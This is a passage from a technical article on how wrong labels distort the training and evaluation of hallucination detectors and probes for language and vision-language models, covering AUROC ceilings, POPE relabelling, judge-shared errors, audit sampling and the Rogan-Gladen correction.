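AUROC avoids this problem. With imperfect labels, the evaluation draws its pairs of one hallucinated and one supported item from the labelled classes instead of the true ones. Let a be the share of items labelled "hallucinated" that are actually supported, and b the share labelled "supported" that are actually hallucinated. If label errors are unrelated to the detector's scores within each true class, there are three cases:

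- Both labels are right, with probability (1 − a)(1 − b). The item labelled "hallucinated" scores higher with probability AUROC.
- One label is wrong, with probability a(1 − b) + b(1 − a). Both items then belong to the same true class, so either is equally likely to score higher.
- Both labels are wrong, with probability ab. The pair is the wrong way round, so the probability is 1 − AUROC.

Adding the cases and simplifying gives

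measured AUROC = (1 − a − b) × AUROC + (a + b)/2

This formula comes from *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015), which derives it from a matching result for balanced error, the average of the error rates on the two classes. As long as a + b is below 1, the detector with the highest measured AUROC also has the highest true AUROC. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) credits the 2015 paper with first showing that wrong labels don't change the best solution for balanced error or AUROC.

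A perfect detector gets a measured AUROC of 1 − (a + b)/2. This ceiling can be surprisingly low when hallucinations are rare, because a and b are the shares of hallucination labels and supported labels that are wrong, not the error rates of the label source. The earlier label source misses 10 of 100 hallucinations and wrongly marks 45 of 900 supported mentions. Only 5.5 percent of its labels are wrong, so a perfect detector would have a measured accuracy of 94.5 percent. But a is 45/135 and b is 10/865, so the AUROC ceiling is 0.83. The F1 ceiling is 0.77.

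The formula also helps interpret the AUROC of about 0.93 that Kogilathota and colleagues' best probes reached on HALP. The labels came from a model judge, and they differed from human labels on 3 percent of a small sample. If a tenth of responses are hallucinated and all the judge's errors are misses, the ceiling is 0.98. If all the errors are false alarms, the ceiling is 0.88, which is below the probes' score. So either a good part of the judge's errors are misses, or the probes reproduce some of its mistakes. The second explanation is plausible because the probes were trained on the judge's labels.

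### The ceiling on POPE

The same formulas apply to a model's "yes" and "no" answers on POPE. *RePOPE* relabelled the benchmark and, on average, confirmed 76.9 percent of the "yes" labels and found 9.3 percent clearly wrong. For the "no" labels, the figures were 94.0 and 1.7 percent.

A perfect answerer would therefore match (76.9 + 94.0)/(86.2 + 95.7), or 94 percent, of POPE's labels on the unambiguous questions. The ambiguous questions have no right answer. If a perfect answerer's choices were unrelated to the annotators' here, it would match half of the labels on these questions, and its total score would be about 90 percent.

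| Subset | Ceiling, unambiguous questions only | Ceiling, ambiguous ones as coin flips | Best accuracy among 17 models | Models above the second ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 94.8% | 91.4% | 94.7% | 11 |
| Popular | 93.5% | 89.5% | 90.5% | 4 |
| Adversarial | 93.6% | 89.0% | 88.6% | 0 |
| Average | 94.0% | 90.0% | 90.5% | 2 |

The model scores cover all 3,000 questions in each subset, so the second ceiling is the right comparison.

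Among the unambiguous labels, 10.8 percent of the "yes" labels (9.3/86.2) and 1.8 percent of the "no" labels (1.7/95.7) are wrong. The AUROC ceiling is therefore 1 − (0.108 + 0.018)/2, or about 0.94. It is the same whether "yes" or "no" is the positive class, because swapping the two error rates leaves the formula unchanged.

Most of the models score above the ceiling on POPE's random subset, and no model is perfect, so the independence assumption behind these ceilings must be wrong. If the ceilings were correct, a difference between 90 and 92 percent on POPE would not be evidence about a model's accuracy.

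### How models score above the ceiling

One innocent explanation is that models treat ambiguous objects as the annotators did. On the random subset, POPE labels 207 of the 226 ambiguous questions "yes". A model that said "yes" to all 226 and answered every other question correctly would match 2,837 of the 3,000 labels, or 94.6 percent. In that case, the model and the annotators are using the same broad idea of what counts as a bear or a car, and neither is wrong to answer "yes".

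It can't be the whole explanation, because to match 2,842 labels, InternVL2.5-26B must also have matched some that are clearly wrong. *RePOPE* changed 139 answers in this subset from "yes" to "no", and the model's false positives rose from 60 to 111. Only those 139 questions can have added false positives, so the model must have said "yes", matching the wrong label, on at least 51 of them, or 37 percent. On questions that POPE had correctly labelled "no", it said "yes" at most 4 percent of the time.

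On the unambiguous questions, the model's true accuracy was 95.7 percent. If the label errors had been independent of the model's errors, it would have scored about 91 percent on these questions against POPE's labels, but it scored at least 94.5 percent. The model therefore made mistakes far more often on the scooters and keyboards that COCO's annotators got wrong than on other images.

The next table applies the same reasoning to two related models. It gives ranges where the published counts do not determine an exact value. It also includes balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on present and absent objects, because the corrected subset has more "no" than "yes" answers.

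| Random subset | InternVL2.5-26B-MPO | InternVL2.5-26B | InternVL2.5-78B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" to absent objects labelled "yes" (of 139) | 78–94 | 51–75 | 21–33 |
| "Yes" to ambiguous objects labelled "yes" (of 207) | 193–207 | 182–201 | 123–135 |
| Accuracy, POPE's labels | 94.4% | 94.7% | 91.1% |
| Accuracy, corrected labels | 93.5% | 95.7% | 96.3% |
| Balanced accuracy, corrected labels | 94.4% | 96.2% | 96.0% |

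The 26B-MPO model scores 3.3 points higher than the 78B model with POPE's labels but 2.8 points lower with the corrected labels. It also trails on balanced accuracy, so the new mix of answers doesn't fully explain the reversal. The evidence is weaker for the plain 26B model, which also falls behind on accuracy but stays slightly ahead on balanced accuracy.

Even without the independence assumption, a detector's true accuracy must lie within e of its measured accuracy, because the two can differ only on the wrongly labelled items. If 10 percent of the labels are wrong, a measured score of 0.86 is compatible with any true accuracy from 0.76 to 0.96. Under the independence assumption, the true accuracy would be 0.95, near the top of that range. *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels* (Lam and Stork, 2003) also derives bounds for the case where the classifier and the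 labeller are not independent.

### Detectors that resemble the label source

Shared errors can have a much larger effect when a model judge makes the labels. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, tested this on TRIVIA+, a text-only benchmark of answers based on supplied documents. They scored the same hallucination detectors against carefully collected human labels and against several deliberately worse sets of labels:

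- *Random flips* reverse 15 percent of the human labels at random.
- *Dissenting annotators* replace 15 percent of them with the labels of individual annotators who had disagreed with the final decision.
- *Judge labels* come from a model judge, which was right on only 74.9 percent of the items.

The table gives each detector's accuracy. The third column gives the accuracy formula's prediction for e = 0.15, assuming the human labels are correct.

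| Detector | Human labels | Random flips, predicted | Random flips, measured | Dissenting annotators | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with three worked examples | 73.8% | 66.7% | 65.6% | 71.6% | 93.0% |
| Judge with optimised prompt | 71.8% | 65.3% | 64.8% | 69.9% | 91.3% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 75.7% | 68.0% | 57.8% | 71.0% | 74.7% |
| Fine-tuned model | 72.7% | 65.9% | 60.5% | 71.6% | 68.5% |

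The formula is accurate to about a point for the first two detectors. The other two did worse than the formula predicts, probably because they output scores and the team picked whichever threshold gave the best F1. If the team picked a new threshold for each set of labels, the flipped labels would have changed the detectors' outputs as well as how those outputs were graded.

The dissenting annotators' labels were wrong as often as the randomly flipped labels but lowered the detectors' scores much less. Chen and colleagues suggest that people make mistakes on hard items, where the detectors also make errors. Random flips mostly affect easy items, where a detector is usually right, so its correct answers are counted as wrong.

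Against the judge's labels, a perfect detector would score 74.9 percent. The judge with worked examples scored 93.0 percent because it uses the same basic prompt as the judge that made the labels and repeats most of its mistakes. On these labels, SelfCheckGPT, which checks whether a model's repeated answers agree with each other, comes third despite having the highest true accuracy of the four, and the judge with the optimised prompt rises from last place to second.

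A detector can also share errors with a label source that works quite differently. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods that use a model's uncertainty to predict whether its answer is wrong, again with text only. It kept the answers fixed and changed only the automatic measure of correctness. One such measure, ROUGE-L F1, counts the overlap between an answer and a short reference, so it tends to mark long answers as wrong. One of the eight methods multiplies the probabilities of all the words in an answer, so it tends to assign higher uncertainty to long answers, and length alone makes its scores agree with the ROUGE-L labels.

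The team confirmed this with a baseline that used only an answer's length. It was competitive with the real methods when word overlap supplied the labels, but came last when a model judge supplied them. The paper's main text describes measured AUROC as unbiased when errors are independent, but its derivation shows that these errors pull AUROC towards 0.5. Independent errors do preserve the ranking of methods, while shared errors can change it.

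Santilli and colleagues recommend model judges because they agreed best with people and depended least on answer length. They warn that a judge's errors will favour any method that uses the same model, but expect the effect to be limited because such errors are infrequent. TRIVIA+ shows how large the effect becomes when the judge is wrong on a quarter of the items. Length may also matter more for captions than for brief answers. In Valjakka and colleagues' tests, even the best judges disagreed with the annotator far more often on long answers. A detector that treats length as a sign of hallucination could therefore score higher when a judge wrongly flags long captions.

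### Human ceilings

Researchers often estimate the best possible score by treating each annotator as a detector. They compare each annotator's labels with the majority label of the others and average the results. A model that reaches this average has supposedly reached the "human ceiling".

Suppose four annotators are each right on 90 percent of items and their errors are independent. The majority of any three is right on 97.2 percent of items. The fourth agrees with that majority on 0.9 × 0.972 + 0.1 × 0.028, or 87.8 percent of items. A detector with a true accuracy of 95 percent would agree with it on 92.5 percent, and a perfect detector on 97.2 percent. Both would score above the human ceiling of 87.8 percent, because that ceiling measures how often one fallible person agrees with imperfect labels.

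Agreement between two individuals gives an even lower figure. After training, TRIVIA+'s annotators were correct about 77 percent of the time. Two people that accurate, with independent errors, would agree on only 65 percent of yes-or-no items, but a perfect detector would match either of them on 77 percent. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) made the same argument with many simulations in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. In practice, Cormack and Kołcz report in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* that the best spam filters make fewer errors than there are in the user feedback used to score them, even when the filters learned from that feedback.

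Shared errors have the opposite effect and can make a perfect detector look worse than people. If all the annotators miss the same hallucinations on 5 percent of items and label the rest correctly, the human ceiling is 100 percent, but a perfect detector would score 95 percent.

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) treats accuracy against combined human labels as a lower bound on true accuracy. The accuracy formula gives the same bound for any detector that is right more than half the time, provided its errors are independent of the errors in the labels. When the detector and the labels share errors, measured accuracy can exceed true accuracy. This happened with the judge-made labels on TRIVIA+, where a true accuracy of about 74 percent was measured as 93 percent.

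A different limit applies when people disagree because an item has no single right label. If a third of annotators would call "teacher" a hallucination, no detector can predict what the next annotator will say more than two-thirds of the time. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, show how to calculate the best possible AUROC from soft labels. Let η be the share of annotators who would mark an item, η′ the share for a second item drawn at random, and θ the average share over all items. Then

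best AUROC = 1 − E[min(η(1 − η′), η′(1 − η))] / (2θ(1 − θ))

where E is the average over pairs of items. The numerator measures how often even the best ranking would put a pair in the wrong order.

In the earlier example of 100 answers, 35 had no marks, 26 had one, 18 had two and 21 had three. With the votes as soft labels, θ is 0.417 and the best possible AUROC is about 0.93. The best possible accuracy is 85 percent, because a detector that always predicts the majority view still contradicts one of the three annotators on each of the 44 disputed answers.

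Both figures are probably too high, because three votes can be unanimous by chance. Ushio and colleagues have a version of the calculation for distorted soft labels, but it needs extra yes-or-no labels and assumes that the distortion preserves the items' order. The calculation also treats every disagreement as real ambiguity, so an annotator's oversight lowers the ceiling too.

### How many more test items noisy labels require

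Label errors also make a test less precise. Gaps between detectors shrink, while the random variation from one sample of items to the next usually grows. Lam and Stork worked out how many noisily labelled items are worth one perfectly labelled item, assuming that the labeller's error rate is known and independent of the classifier's errors. Under those assumptions, with M as the measured accuracy, comparing the sampling variances gives

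noisy items per clean item = M(1 − M) / [A(1 − A)(1 − 2e)²]

If a detector's true accuracy is 0.95 and 10 percent of the labels are wrong, its measured accuracy is 0.86. A team would need 4,000 items with these label errors to estimate the true accuracy as precisely as with 1,000 correctly labeled items.

| True accuracy | 5% of labels wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.4 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
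| 95% | 2.2 | 4.0 | 10.4 |
| 99% | 6.9 | 15.2 | 45.9 |

Rough labels can be good value for testing a mediocre detector, since two of them may well cost less than one careful label. When a detector is very good, most of its apparent errors are label errors, so a small, carefully labelled test set is likely to be a better use of the money.

Comparing two detectors is easier if both judge the same items. When they disagree on a yes-or-no item, exactly one of them matches the label, whether or not the label is correct. Label errors therefore don't change the number of items on which the detectors disagree. They only shrink the measured gap between the detectors, so the required sample grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the fraction of labels that are wrong. This factor is 1.6 when 10 percent of labels are wrong and 2.8 when 20 percent are.

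Suppose two detectors have true accuracies of 95 and 90 percent and disagree on 9 percent of items. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference in accuracy at the 5 percent significance level, a team that tests both detectors on the same items would need about 275 correctly labeled items, or about 435 if 10 percent of the labels are wrong. If the team tests each detector on a separate sample, it would need about 430 correctly labeled items per detector, or about 1,315 with the same rate of label errors.

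Adding items doesn't reduce the effect of shared errors. It only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong number.

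## What detectors and probes learn from wrong labels

A wrong training label can change what a hallucination detector learns, whereas a wrong test label affects the grade for one item. Some kinds of training label error limit the detector to the accuracy of its labels, but with others it can end up more accurate than they are.

### Three kinds of error and one probe

Suppose a probe can distinguish only three groups of object mentions. Of 1,000 mentions, 600 name prominent objects for which the model has a strong visual signal, and 5 percent of these are hallucinated. Another 200 name small background objects, and 10 percent of these are hallucinated. The last 200 name prominent objects for which the model has a weak visual signal, and 75 percent of these are hallucinated. For each group, the probe learns what share of mentions are labeled as hallucinated and flags the whole group if that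 share is above half.

The first three rows of the table show that share under four sets of labels.

| | Perfect labels | 20% flipped at random | 40% of hallucinations missed | Background objects always marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent, strong signal | 5% | 23% | 3% | 5% |
| Small background | 10% | 26% | 6% | 100% |
| Prominent, weak signal | 75% | 65% | 45% | 75% |
| Labels that are right | 100% | 80% | 92% | 82% |
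| Probe's true accuracy | 90% | 90% | 80% | 74% |

With random flips, the probe still flags only the weak-signal group. It is right on 90 percent of mentions even though only 80 percent of its labels are right. To see why, let η be the true share of hallucinations among mentions that look alike to the probe, m the label source's miss rate and f its false alarm rate. Then

share with a hallucination label = f + (1 − m − f)η

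If labels flip at random, both rates equal e, and the share becomes e + (1 − 2e)η. When e is below 50 percent, the share is above half exactly when η is, so the best classifier stays the same.

Random flips do slow learning. With 25 perfect labels from the weak-signal group, the majority would be "supported" only 0.3 percent of the time, but with 20 percent of labels flipped, this rises to 6 percent. Getting back to 0.3 percent takes about 75 labels. In general, flipping a fraction e of the labels multiplies the training data needed by roughly 1/(1 − 2e)², the same factor as for a test set that compares two detectors.

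The third set of labels has far fewer errors than the second, but they all go in one direction. No group reaches half, so the probe flags nothing and misses every hallucination. With unequal error rates, the probe flags a group only if

η > (0.5 − f) / (1 − m − f)

which here is 83 percent instead of 50. The order of the groups hasn't changed, so the probe's AUROC is the same as with perfect labels, in line with Menon and colleagues' result. This holds as long as m + f is below 1. Someone who knows the error rates can repair the probe by flagging groups whose labelled share is above (1 + f − m)/2, or 30 percent in this case.

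Changing the threshold cannot fix the last probe. Its labeller always marks small background objects as hallucinated, and the probe learns to do the same, so it gives 180 supported mentions the highest hallucination scores. More labels from the same source would only reinforce this error. The probe's true AUROC falls from 0.86 to 0.70, but if the same labeller also supplies the test labels, its measured AUROC is 0.94 and its measured accuracy is 92 percent. A probe that correctly flagged only the weak-signal group would get 72 percent accuracy on that test.

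The favourable result for random flips assumes that the probe has enough data and can represent the true shares. A large network can memorise individual wrong labels, and a very simple probe may learn a different boundary even when the errors are random.

### A probe that outperforms its labels

Wang and Lai (2026), in *CLOSE*, trained a probe without any human or dataset labels as targets. They started from four signals in the activations of a model that was writing captions. For each object mention, these measure:

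- how much the activations change when a plain grey image replaces the photograph
- how unusual the activations are compared with those for mentions in other images
- how much visual information has faded since the caption began
- how undecided the model is about its next word

The signals are unreliable on their own. On COCO, the fading signal had an AUROC of 0.72 for LLaVA-1.5-7B but 0.51, close to chance, for Qwen3-VL-8B. The unusualness signal had an AUROC of 0.53 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.71 for Qwen3-VL-8B.

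Wang and Lai ranked mentions on each signal and added up the ranks. They gave the riskiest 12.5 percent of mentions a "hallucinated" pseudo-label and the safest 50 percent a "real" one, and left out the rest. They then trained a linear probe on these pseudo-labels. In each of ten further rounds, they made new pseudo-labels from a mixture of the probe's own ranking (80 percent) and the original evidence (20 percent), and retrained the probe.

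On COCO captions by Qwen3-VL-8B, the combined signals had an AUROC of 0.78, and the probe trained on their pseudo-labels reached 0.905 using only 200 unlabelled images. The theory predicts roughly this result when errors are fairly random. The signals fail on different mentions, so many of their errors don't form a pattern that a linear probe can learn. Leaving out the middle of the ranking also removes the pseudo-labels most likely to be wrong.

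The probe reached 90 to 94 percent of the performance of a similar probe trained on real labels. This appears to be a ratio of AUROCs, which would understate the gap because random guessing already gives 0.5. For example, 92 percent of 0.95 is 0.874, which is only 83 percent of the way from 0.5 to 0.95.

The test labels are the official annotations of COCO and another benchmark, AMBER, so training and test labels come from different sources. However, Wang and Lai used official annotations for 1,160 development images to choose which layers to read, so the separation is only partial.

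The full CLOSE system combines the probe with the model's own answer to "Is there a *X* in this image?" and makes the model rewrite risky mentions. At its strictest setting for Qwen3-VL-8B, the number of hallucinations by CHAIR's count fell from 440 to 137. Most of the remaining 137 were CHAIR's own miscounts, such as treating "seated" as an object. These miscounts fell only from 127 to 123, while the other hallucinations fell from 313 to 14. Training on CHAIR's labels would have favored removing the miscounts too. However, the counts don't show whether CLOSE checked those words and accepted them or never checked them.

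CLOSE did identify one limitation of the official annotations, their fixed vocabulary. On 500 AMBER images, two passes by a model judge found 312 hallucinations in the original captions, 153 of them outside that vocabulary. When CLOSE checked only official object names, it removed every hallucination within the vocabulary, but the model replaced some of them with other absent objects, and the number outside the vocabulary rose to 210. The official metric would show no hallucinations, even though the total fell by only a third. With a much larger vocabulary, the total fell to 9, but the captions also lost 24 percent of the real objects.

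### Probes tested on their own label source

Researchers usually train and test other current probes on labels from the same source. Kogilathota and colleagues used GPT-4's labels for both in HALP, and Zohrabi and colleagues used CHAIR's in HaloProbe. In *VIB-Probe*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained and tested their probe separately on each of four datasets, including M-HalDetect, which has human labels.

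| Probe | Training labels | Test labels | Same source? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HALP | GPT-4 as judge | GPT-4 as judge | yes | about 0.93 at best |
| HaloProbe | CHAIR | CHAIR | yes | 0.935 |
| VIB-Probe on POPE | POPE's answers | POPE's answers | yes | 0.96 |
| VIB-Probe on AMBER | AMBER's answers | AMBER's answers | yes | 0.84 |
| VIB-Probe on M-HalDetect | human annotators | human annotators | yes | 0.87 |
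| VIB-Probe on COCO captions | caption labels | caption labels | yes | 0.75 |
| CLOSE, probe alone | pseudo-labels | COCO and AMBER annotations | no | 0.88–0.92 |

The scores come from different data, so they don't show which probe is best. In the rows with a shared source, a high score could mean that the probe recognises hallucinations, imitates the labeller, or does some of both.

HALP's results suggest one way a probe can imitate a labeller. Its best probes read the model's activations at the last token of the question, and in the final layer their AUROC averaged 0.87 over eight models. The average was lower within each of the eight subject areas that Kogilathota and colleagues report. It was 0.86 for recognising attributes, 0.69 for knowledge and identity, and 0.46 for questions about time and video, where the judge flagged 47 percent of answers.

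Part of the overall score therefore probably comes from telling risky kinds of question from safe ones. That is useful if the judge, GPT-4, flags answers to each kind at the right rate. But GPT-4 doesn't see the image, and if it wrongly flags more answers to some kinds of question, a probe can predict those flags from the question alone. A probe given only the type of question would show how much of the 0.87 requires no knowledge of the image.

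HaloProbe describes a similar problem. In LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions, hallucinated objects tend to appear late and only once, while real objects appear earlier and more often. A detector can easily learn these patterns and be misled by them. Across all mentions, the model attends more to the image when it names real objects than when it names hallucinated ones, because its attention to the image falls as a caption goes on and hallucinated objects come later. At most individual positions in the caption, it attends to the image as much or more when it names hallucinated objects.

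Zohrabi and colleagues therefore split the work between two estimators. The first estimates f, the probability that an object is real, mainly from the model's internal signals. Its training data are balanced so that position and repetition alone can't predict the label. The second estimates g, the probability that the object is real given only position and repetition. The final probability is

p = fg / [fg + (1 − f)(1 − g)]

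For example, with the same internal evidence (f = 0.4), an early mention with g = 0.95 gets a final probability of 0.93, while a late mention with g = 0.6 gets 0.5.

This prevents the first estimator from relying on position, but the second still learns its probabilities from CHAIR. Models may well mention small background objects late in a caption, and COCO's annotators are more likely to have overlooked those objects. If so, some of the link between late mentions and hallucination labels comes from missing annotations, and HaloProbe would learn that link and score higher for it when tested against CHAIR.

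HaloProbe's 90 percent accuracy is only a modest improvement over calling every object real, which gives more than 84 percent. For the "real" class, its precision is 92.5 percent and its recall is 95.8 percent. Based on these figures, it labels as real about 39 percent of the mentions that CHAIR marks as hallucinated.

VIB-Probe takes the outputs of all the model's attention heads, the components that move information between image and text, and compresses them into 256 numbers. Its training loss adds a penalty for keeping information that doesn't help predict the label:

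loss = prediction error + β × information kept

where β sets the strength of the penalty. On M-HalDetect, removing the penalty lowered the area under the precision-recall curve from 82 to 72 percent for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Compression probably makes it harder to memorise individual wrong labels. It can't filter out a labeller's regular habits, because those do help predict the labels.

Zhang and colleagues also trained their probe on POPE's popular subset and tested it on M-HalDetect, where it lost less performance than a simpler probe, whose score fell by 32.4 percent. Testing whether a probe imitates errors in its training labels requires test labels from a different source. M-HalDetect meets this requirement because people labeled its responses, while POPE's labels come from COCO's annotations. But the task also changes, from yes-or-no answers to passages of long descriptions, so either change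 could explain the loss. Transfer to POPE's other two subsets is weaker evidence because all three subsets share the same "yes" questions. If the probe was trained on the whole popular subset, it had already seen those questions, including the ones with wrong labels.

### Training on deliberately wrong labels

Chen and colleagues used TRIVIA+, their text-only benchmark, to test how noisy training labels affect a hallucination detector. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model as the detector on different sets of labels and scored every version against the same clean human labels.

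| Training labels | Labels that are wrong | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean human labels | – | 0.663 | 72.7% |
| Random flips | 15% | 0.631 | 73.2% |
| Dissenting labels from all annotators | 15% | 0.632 | 68.4% |
| All dissenting labels from a few annotators | 15% | 0.638 | 69.8% |
| Model judge | about 25% | 0.643 | 70.1% |

All the noisy sets lowered F1, but only by 0.02 to 0.03. The paper's introduction describes errors that depend on the item as especially harmful, but its results section reports no significant difference between these and random flips. The judge's labels had the most errors but lowered F1 the least. The differences between the sets are so small that this ranking could easily be due to chance.

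The experiment also hides some of the harm that the theory predicts, because Chen and colleagues again chose the threshold with the best F1, which would repair much of the damage from one-sided errors. Even with clean labels, the detector's accuracy was only 72.7 percent, so wrong labels weren't its main problem.

Model judges with worked examples in their prompts were less sensitive to labelling errors. One had an F1 of 0.692 with clean examples and between 0.685 and 0.692 with the noisy human labels. Its prompt contains only three examples, so a labeller's biases have little effect on its judgments, but changing the examples doesn't remove the judge's own biases.

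### A judge that marks down hedged answers

In *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, Fujikawa and Sato (2026) trained and tested text-only probes on labels from the same judge, GPT-5 mini. They warn that such a probe could learn the judge's peculiarities instead of factual errors, and they audited the judge on TruthfulQA, a set of questions with human-labelled answers.

| | People: incorrect | People: correct |
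|---|---|---|
| Judge: incorrect | 869 | 83 |
| Judge: correct | 4 | 897 |

The judge agreed with people on 95.3 percent of these answers. It missed only 0.5 percent of the wrong answers but marked 8.5 percent of the correct ones as wrong. Those correct answers typically had hedged or incomplete wording, so a probe trained on the judge's labels could learn to treat hedging as a sign of hallucination. A test that used the same judge's labels would score that mistake as correct. Random errors at the same rates would do little harm, since by the formula above they would move the probe's threshold only from 50 to 46 percent.

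The 95.3 percent agreement figure also excludes some difficult cases. When GPT-5 mini marks an answer as wrong, it checks again using only its own knowledge, and the answer is discarded if the second verdict is "correct". This removed 147 of the 2,000 audited answers. Agreement on the full sample was between 88 and 96 percent, depending on how many of those first verdicts were right. On SQuAD, one of the datasets used for the probes, the same rule discarded between 18 and 25 percent of answers, so the probes were neither trained nor tested on many of the disputed cases.

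The audit's error rates don't apply to every dataset either. The judge marked 406 of Llama-3.3-70B's 5,362 TriviaQA answers as hallucinated. At a false alarm rate of 8.5 percent, it would have marked about 454 even if every answer had been correct, so its false alarm rate on TriviaQA must be lower. The number of false alarms among the 406 is unknown.

The labels are least certain for LongFact, a set of prompts that ask for long answers and have no reference answers. GPT-5 mini judges the responses from its own knowledge. When Fujikawa and Sato asked two models for numbered answers of a set length, the measured hallucination rate fell from 84 to 12 percent for one model and from 73 to 15 percent for the other. They attribute the drop to changes in what the models wrote, which may be right, but the audit can't rule out that GPT-5 mini was also less likely to label tidy, structured answers as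 hallucinated.

### Calibration on the backbone's own answers

Even when all its labels come from humans, a hallucination detector can learn the wrong thing. Mickus and colleagues adapted HalluShift++, a detector that uses a model's internal signals, to SHEEP. They ran LLaVA-NeXT over each image, question and answer, including answers by other models, and trained a classifier on its activations to assign each token an error type or "no hallucination". The classifier performed poorly, with a precision of 0.23, recall of 0.51 and F1 of 0.20 on randomly sampled answers.

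Most tokens aren't hallucinated, so the team tried to improve the threshold for "no hallucination". They calibrated it on answers from one source at a time and measured the change in F1 on answers from every source. Calibrating on LLaVA-NeXT's own answers lowered F1 by about 0.01, whichever source the test answers came from. Calibrating on human-written answers or on those of the other four models raised it by 0.04 to 0.08.

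Mickus and colleagues take this as an illustration of how model-dependent benchmarks can introduce bias. A model's activations may differ when it reads its own text, so a threshold set on that text would work poorly on other text. This doesn't explain why F1 also fell, by 0.007, on LLaVA-NeXT's own answers. That drop may have occurred because the calibration separated "no hallucination" from everything else, while F1 also depends on the error types. The study used only one backbone, so something else about LLaVA-NeXT's answers could be responsible. The effect comes from whose answers set the threshold, not from wrong labels.

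### An experiment to tell the two apart

To find out whether a probe has learned to recognise hallucinations or to imitate its labeller, researchers need to change the label source and keep everything else fixed. One model should write all the responses, and the unit and labelling criterion should be the same throughout. The experiment then has four steps:

1. Split the responses by image into a training set and a test set.
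2. Label both sets with the source under study, such as CHAIR or a model judge.
3. Have several people label the test set independently with the image in view, then resolve their disagreements with care. They should not see the source's labels.
4. Train one probe on the source's labels and a second on careful human labels for the same training items, and score both against the human test labels.

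The most informative test items are those where the label source and the careful human labels disagree. In the example at the start of this section, the labeller who always marks background objects is wrong on 180 mentions, and the probe trained on those labels repeats the error on all 180. When labels are flipped at random, 200 are wrong, but the probe repeats only 10 percent of the errors. Comparing label error rates would hardly distinguish the two sources, because they are about equally accurate.

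The second probe is necessary because some items are hard to label. If a blurred spoon handle looks like a knife, a probe that was never trained on the source's labels may still make the same mistake as the source. Suppose the first probe repeats 60 percent of the source's errors and the second repeats 35 percent. The difference of 25 percentage points is the best estimate of the share of errors that the first probe repeats because it learned from the source's labels.

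This experiment could partly use existing data. M-HalDetect contains descriptions of COCO images, so researchers could label the object mentions with CHAIR, train a probe on those labels and test it on human labels. The existing human labels cover every kind of error, so people would need to relabel the object mentions in the test set.

The test set must be large enough to include enough disagreements for a precise estimate. If the source is wrong on 10 percent of items, 1,000 test items contain only about 100 of its errors, so a measured repetition rate of 50 percent has a 95 percent interval of about 40 to 60 percent. Narrowing that interval to 45 to 55 percent would take nearly 4,000 items.

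## Estimating and correcting label errors

The experiment above needs careful human labels for a whole test set, but a few hundred labeled examples, called an audit sample, are often enough to estimate how often a label source is wrong. Researchers can use the estimated error rates to correct a measured hallucination rate, but not the individual labels behind it.

### Drawing an audit sample

An audit compares the source's labels with the careful ones and gives two rates:

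- *Sensitivity* is the share of hallucinated items that the source marks, or one minus its miss rate.
- *Specificity* is the share of supported items that it passes, or one minus its false alarm rate.

The hypothetical object detector from earlier correctly flagged 95 of 100 hallucinated mentions and wrongly flagged 135 of 900 supported ones as hallucinated, so its sensitivity is 0.95 and its specificity is 0.85.

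The simplest audit checks a random sample of the benchmark's items. If 10 percent of mentions are hallucinated, 200 random mentions will contain only about 20 hallucinations. A source that marks 19 of those 20 could have a true sensitivity from 76 to 99 percent.

A team can also sample marked and passed items separately, as long as it weights the results. Suppose it audits 100 of the object detector's 230 marks and 100 of its 770 passes. Each audited mark then stands for 2.3 mentions and each audited pass for 7.7. If people find 41 hallucinations among the audited marks and one among the audited passes, the estimated total is 94 + 8 = 102, and the estimated sensitivity is 92 percent. One more hallucination among the audited passes would lower that estimate to 86 percent.

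For *DASH*, Augustin and colleagues instead checked ten images for each of 380 objects. This measures the average error rate over objects. An object with thousands of images counts the same as one with a few dozen, so the error rate over all the images could be higher or lower.

Auditors should not see the labels they are checking. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) audits a model judge that checks recommended titles against a catalogue. The labelling form showed the judge's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this biases people towards agreeing with it. Such an audit probably underestimates error rates.

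### Why relabelling only the disagreements misleads

Rechecking only the items on which a model and the label disagree saves work, but it can greatly overstate the error rate across all labels. When Augustin and colleagues did this for PaliGemma's "yes" answers on POPE, 25.5 percent of the "no" labels they checked were wrong. At that rate, about 1,150 of the 4,500 "no" labels would be wrong, but the full relabelling in *RePOPE* implies fewer than 80.

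Rechecking only the disagreements between model and label also misses errors that the two share. Suppose 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and a model gives 100 wrong answers, 50 of which match wrong labels. The model matches 900 labels in total, so its measured and true accuracy are both 90 percent. If a team then rechecks the 100 disagreements and corrects the 50 wrong labels among them, measured accuracy rises to 95 percent, while true accuracy is still 90 percent.

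The other 50 wrong labels remain, and all of them match the model's mistakes. A second model with the same true accuracy, but whose errors are all on other items, would score 85 percent on the "corrected" benchmark.

Medical researchers call this procedure discrepancy analysis. They retest only the patients for whom a new test disagrees with an imperfect reference test. The systematic review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* says the method is typically not recommended because its estimates are biased. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* gives it as an example of how checking only some patients' true status can introduce bias. Rechecking disagreements is still an efficient way to find labels that need fixing, but to estimate an error rate, a team must also check a random sample of the items on which the model and label agree.

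### Correcting the rate

The share of items that a source marks is a mixture of correct marks and false alarms:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 for disease screening:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

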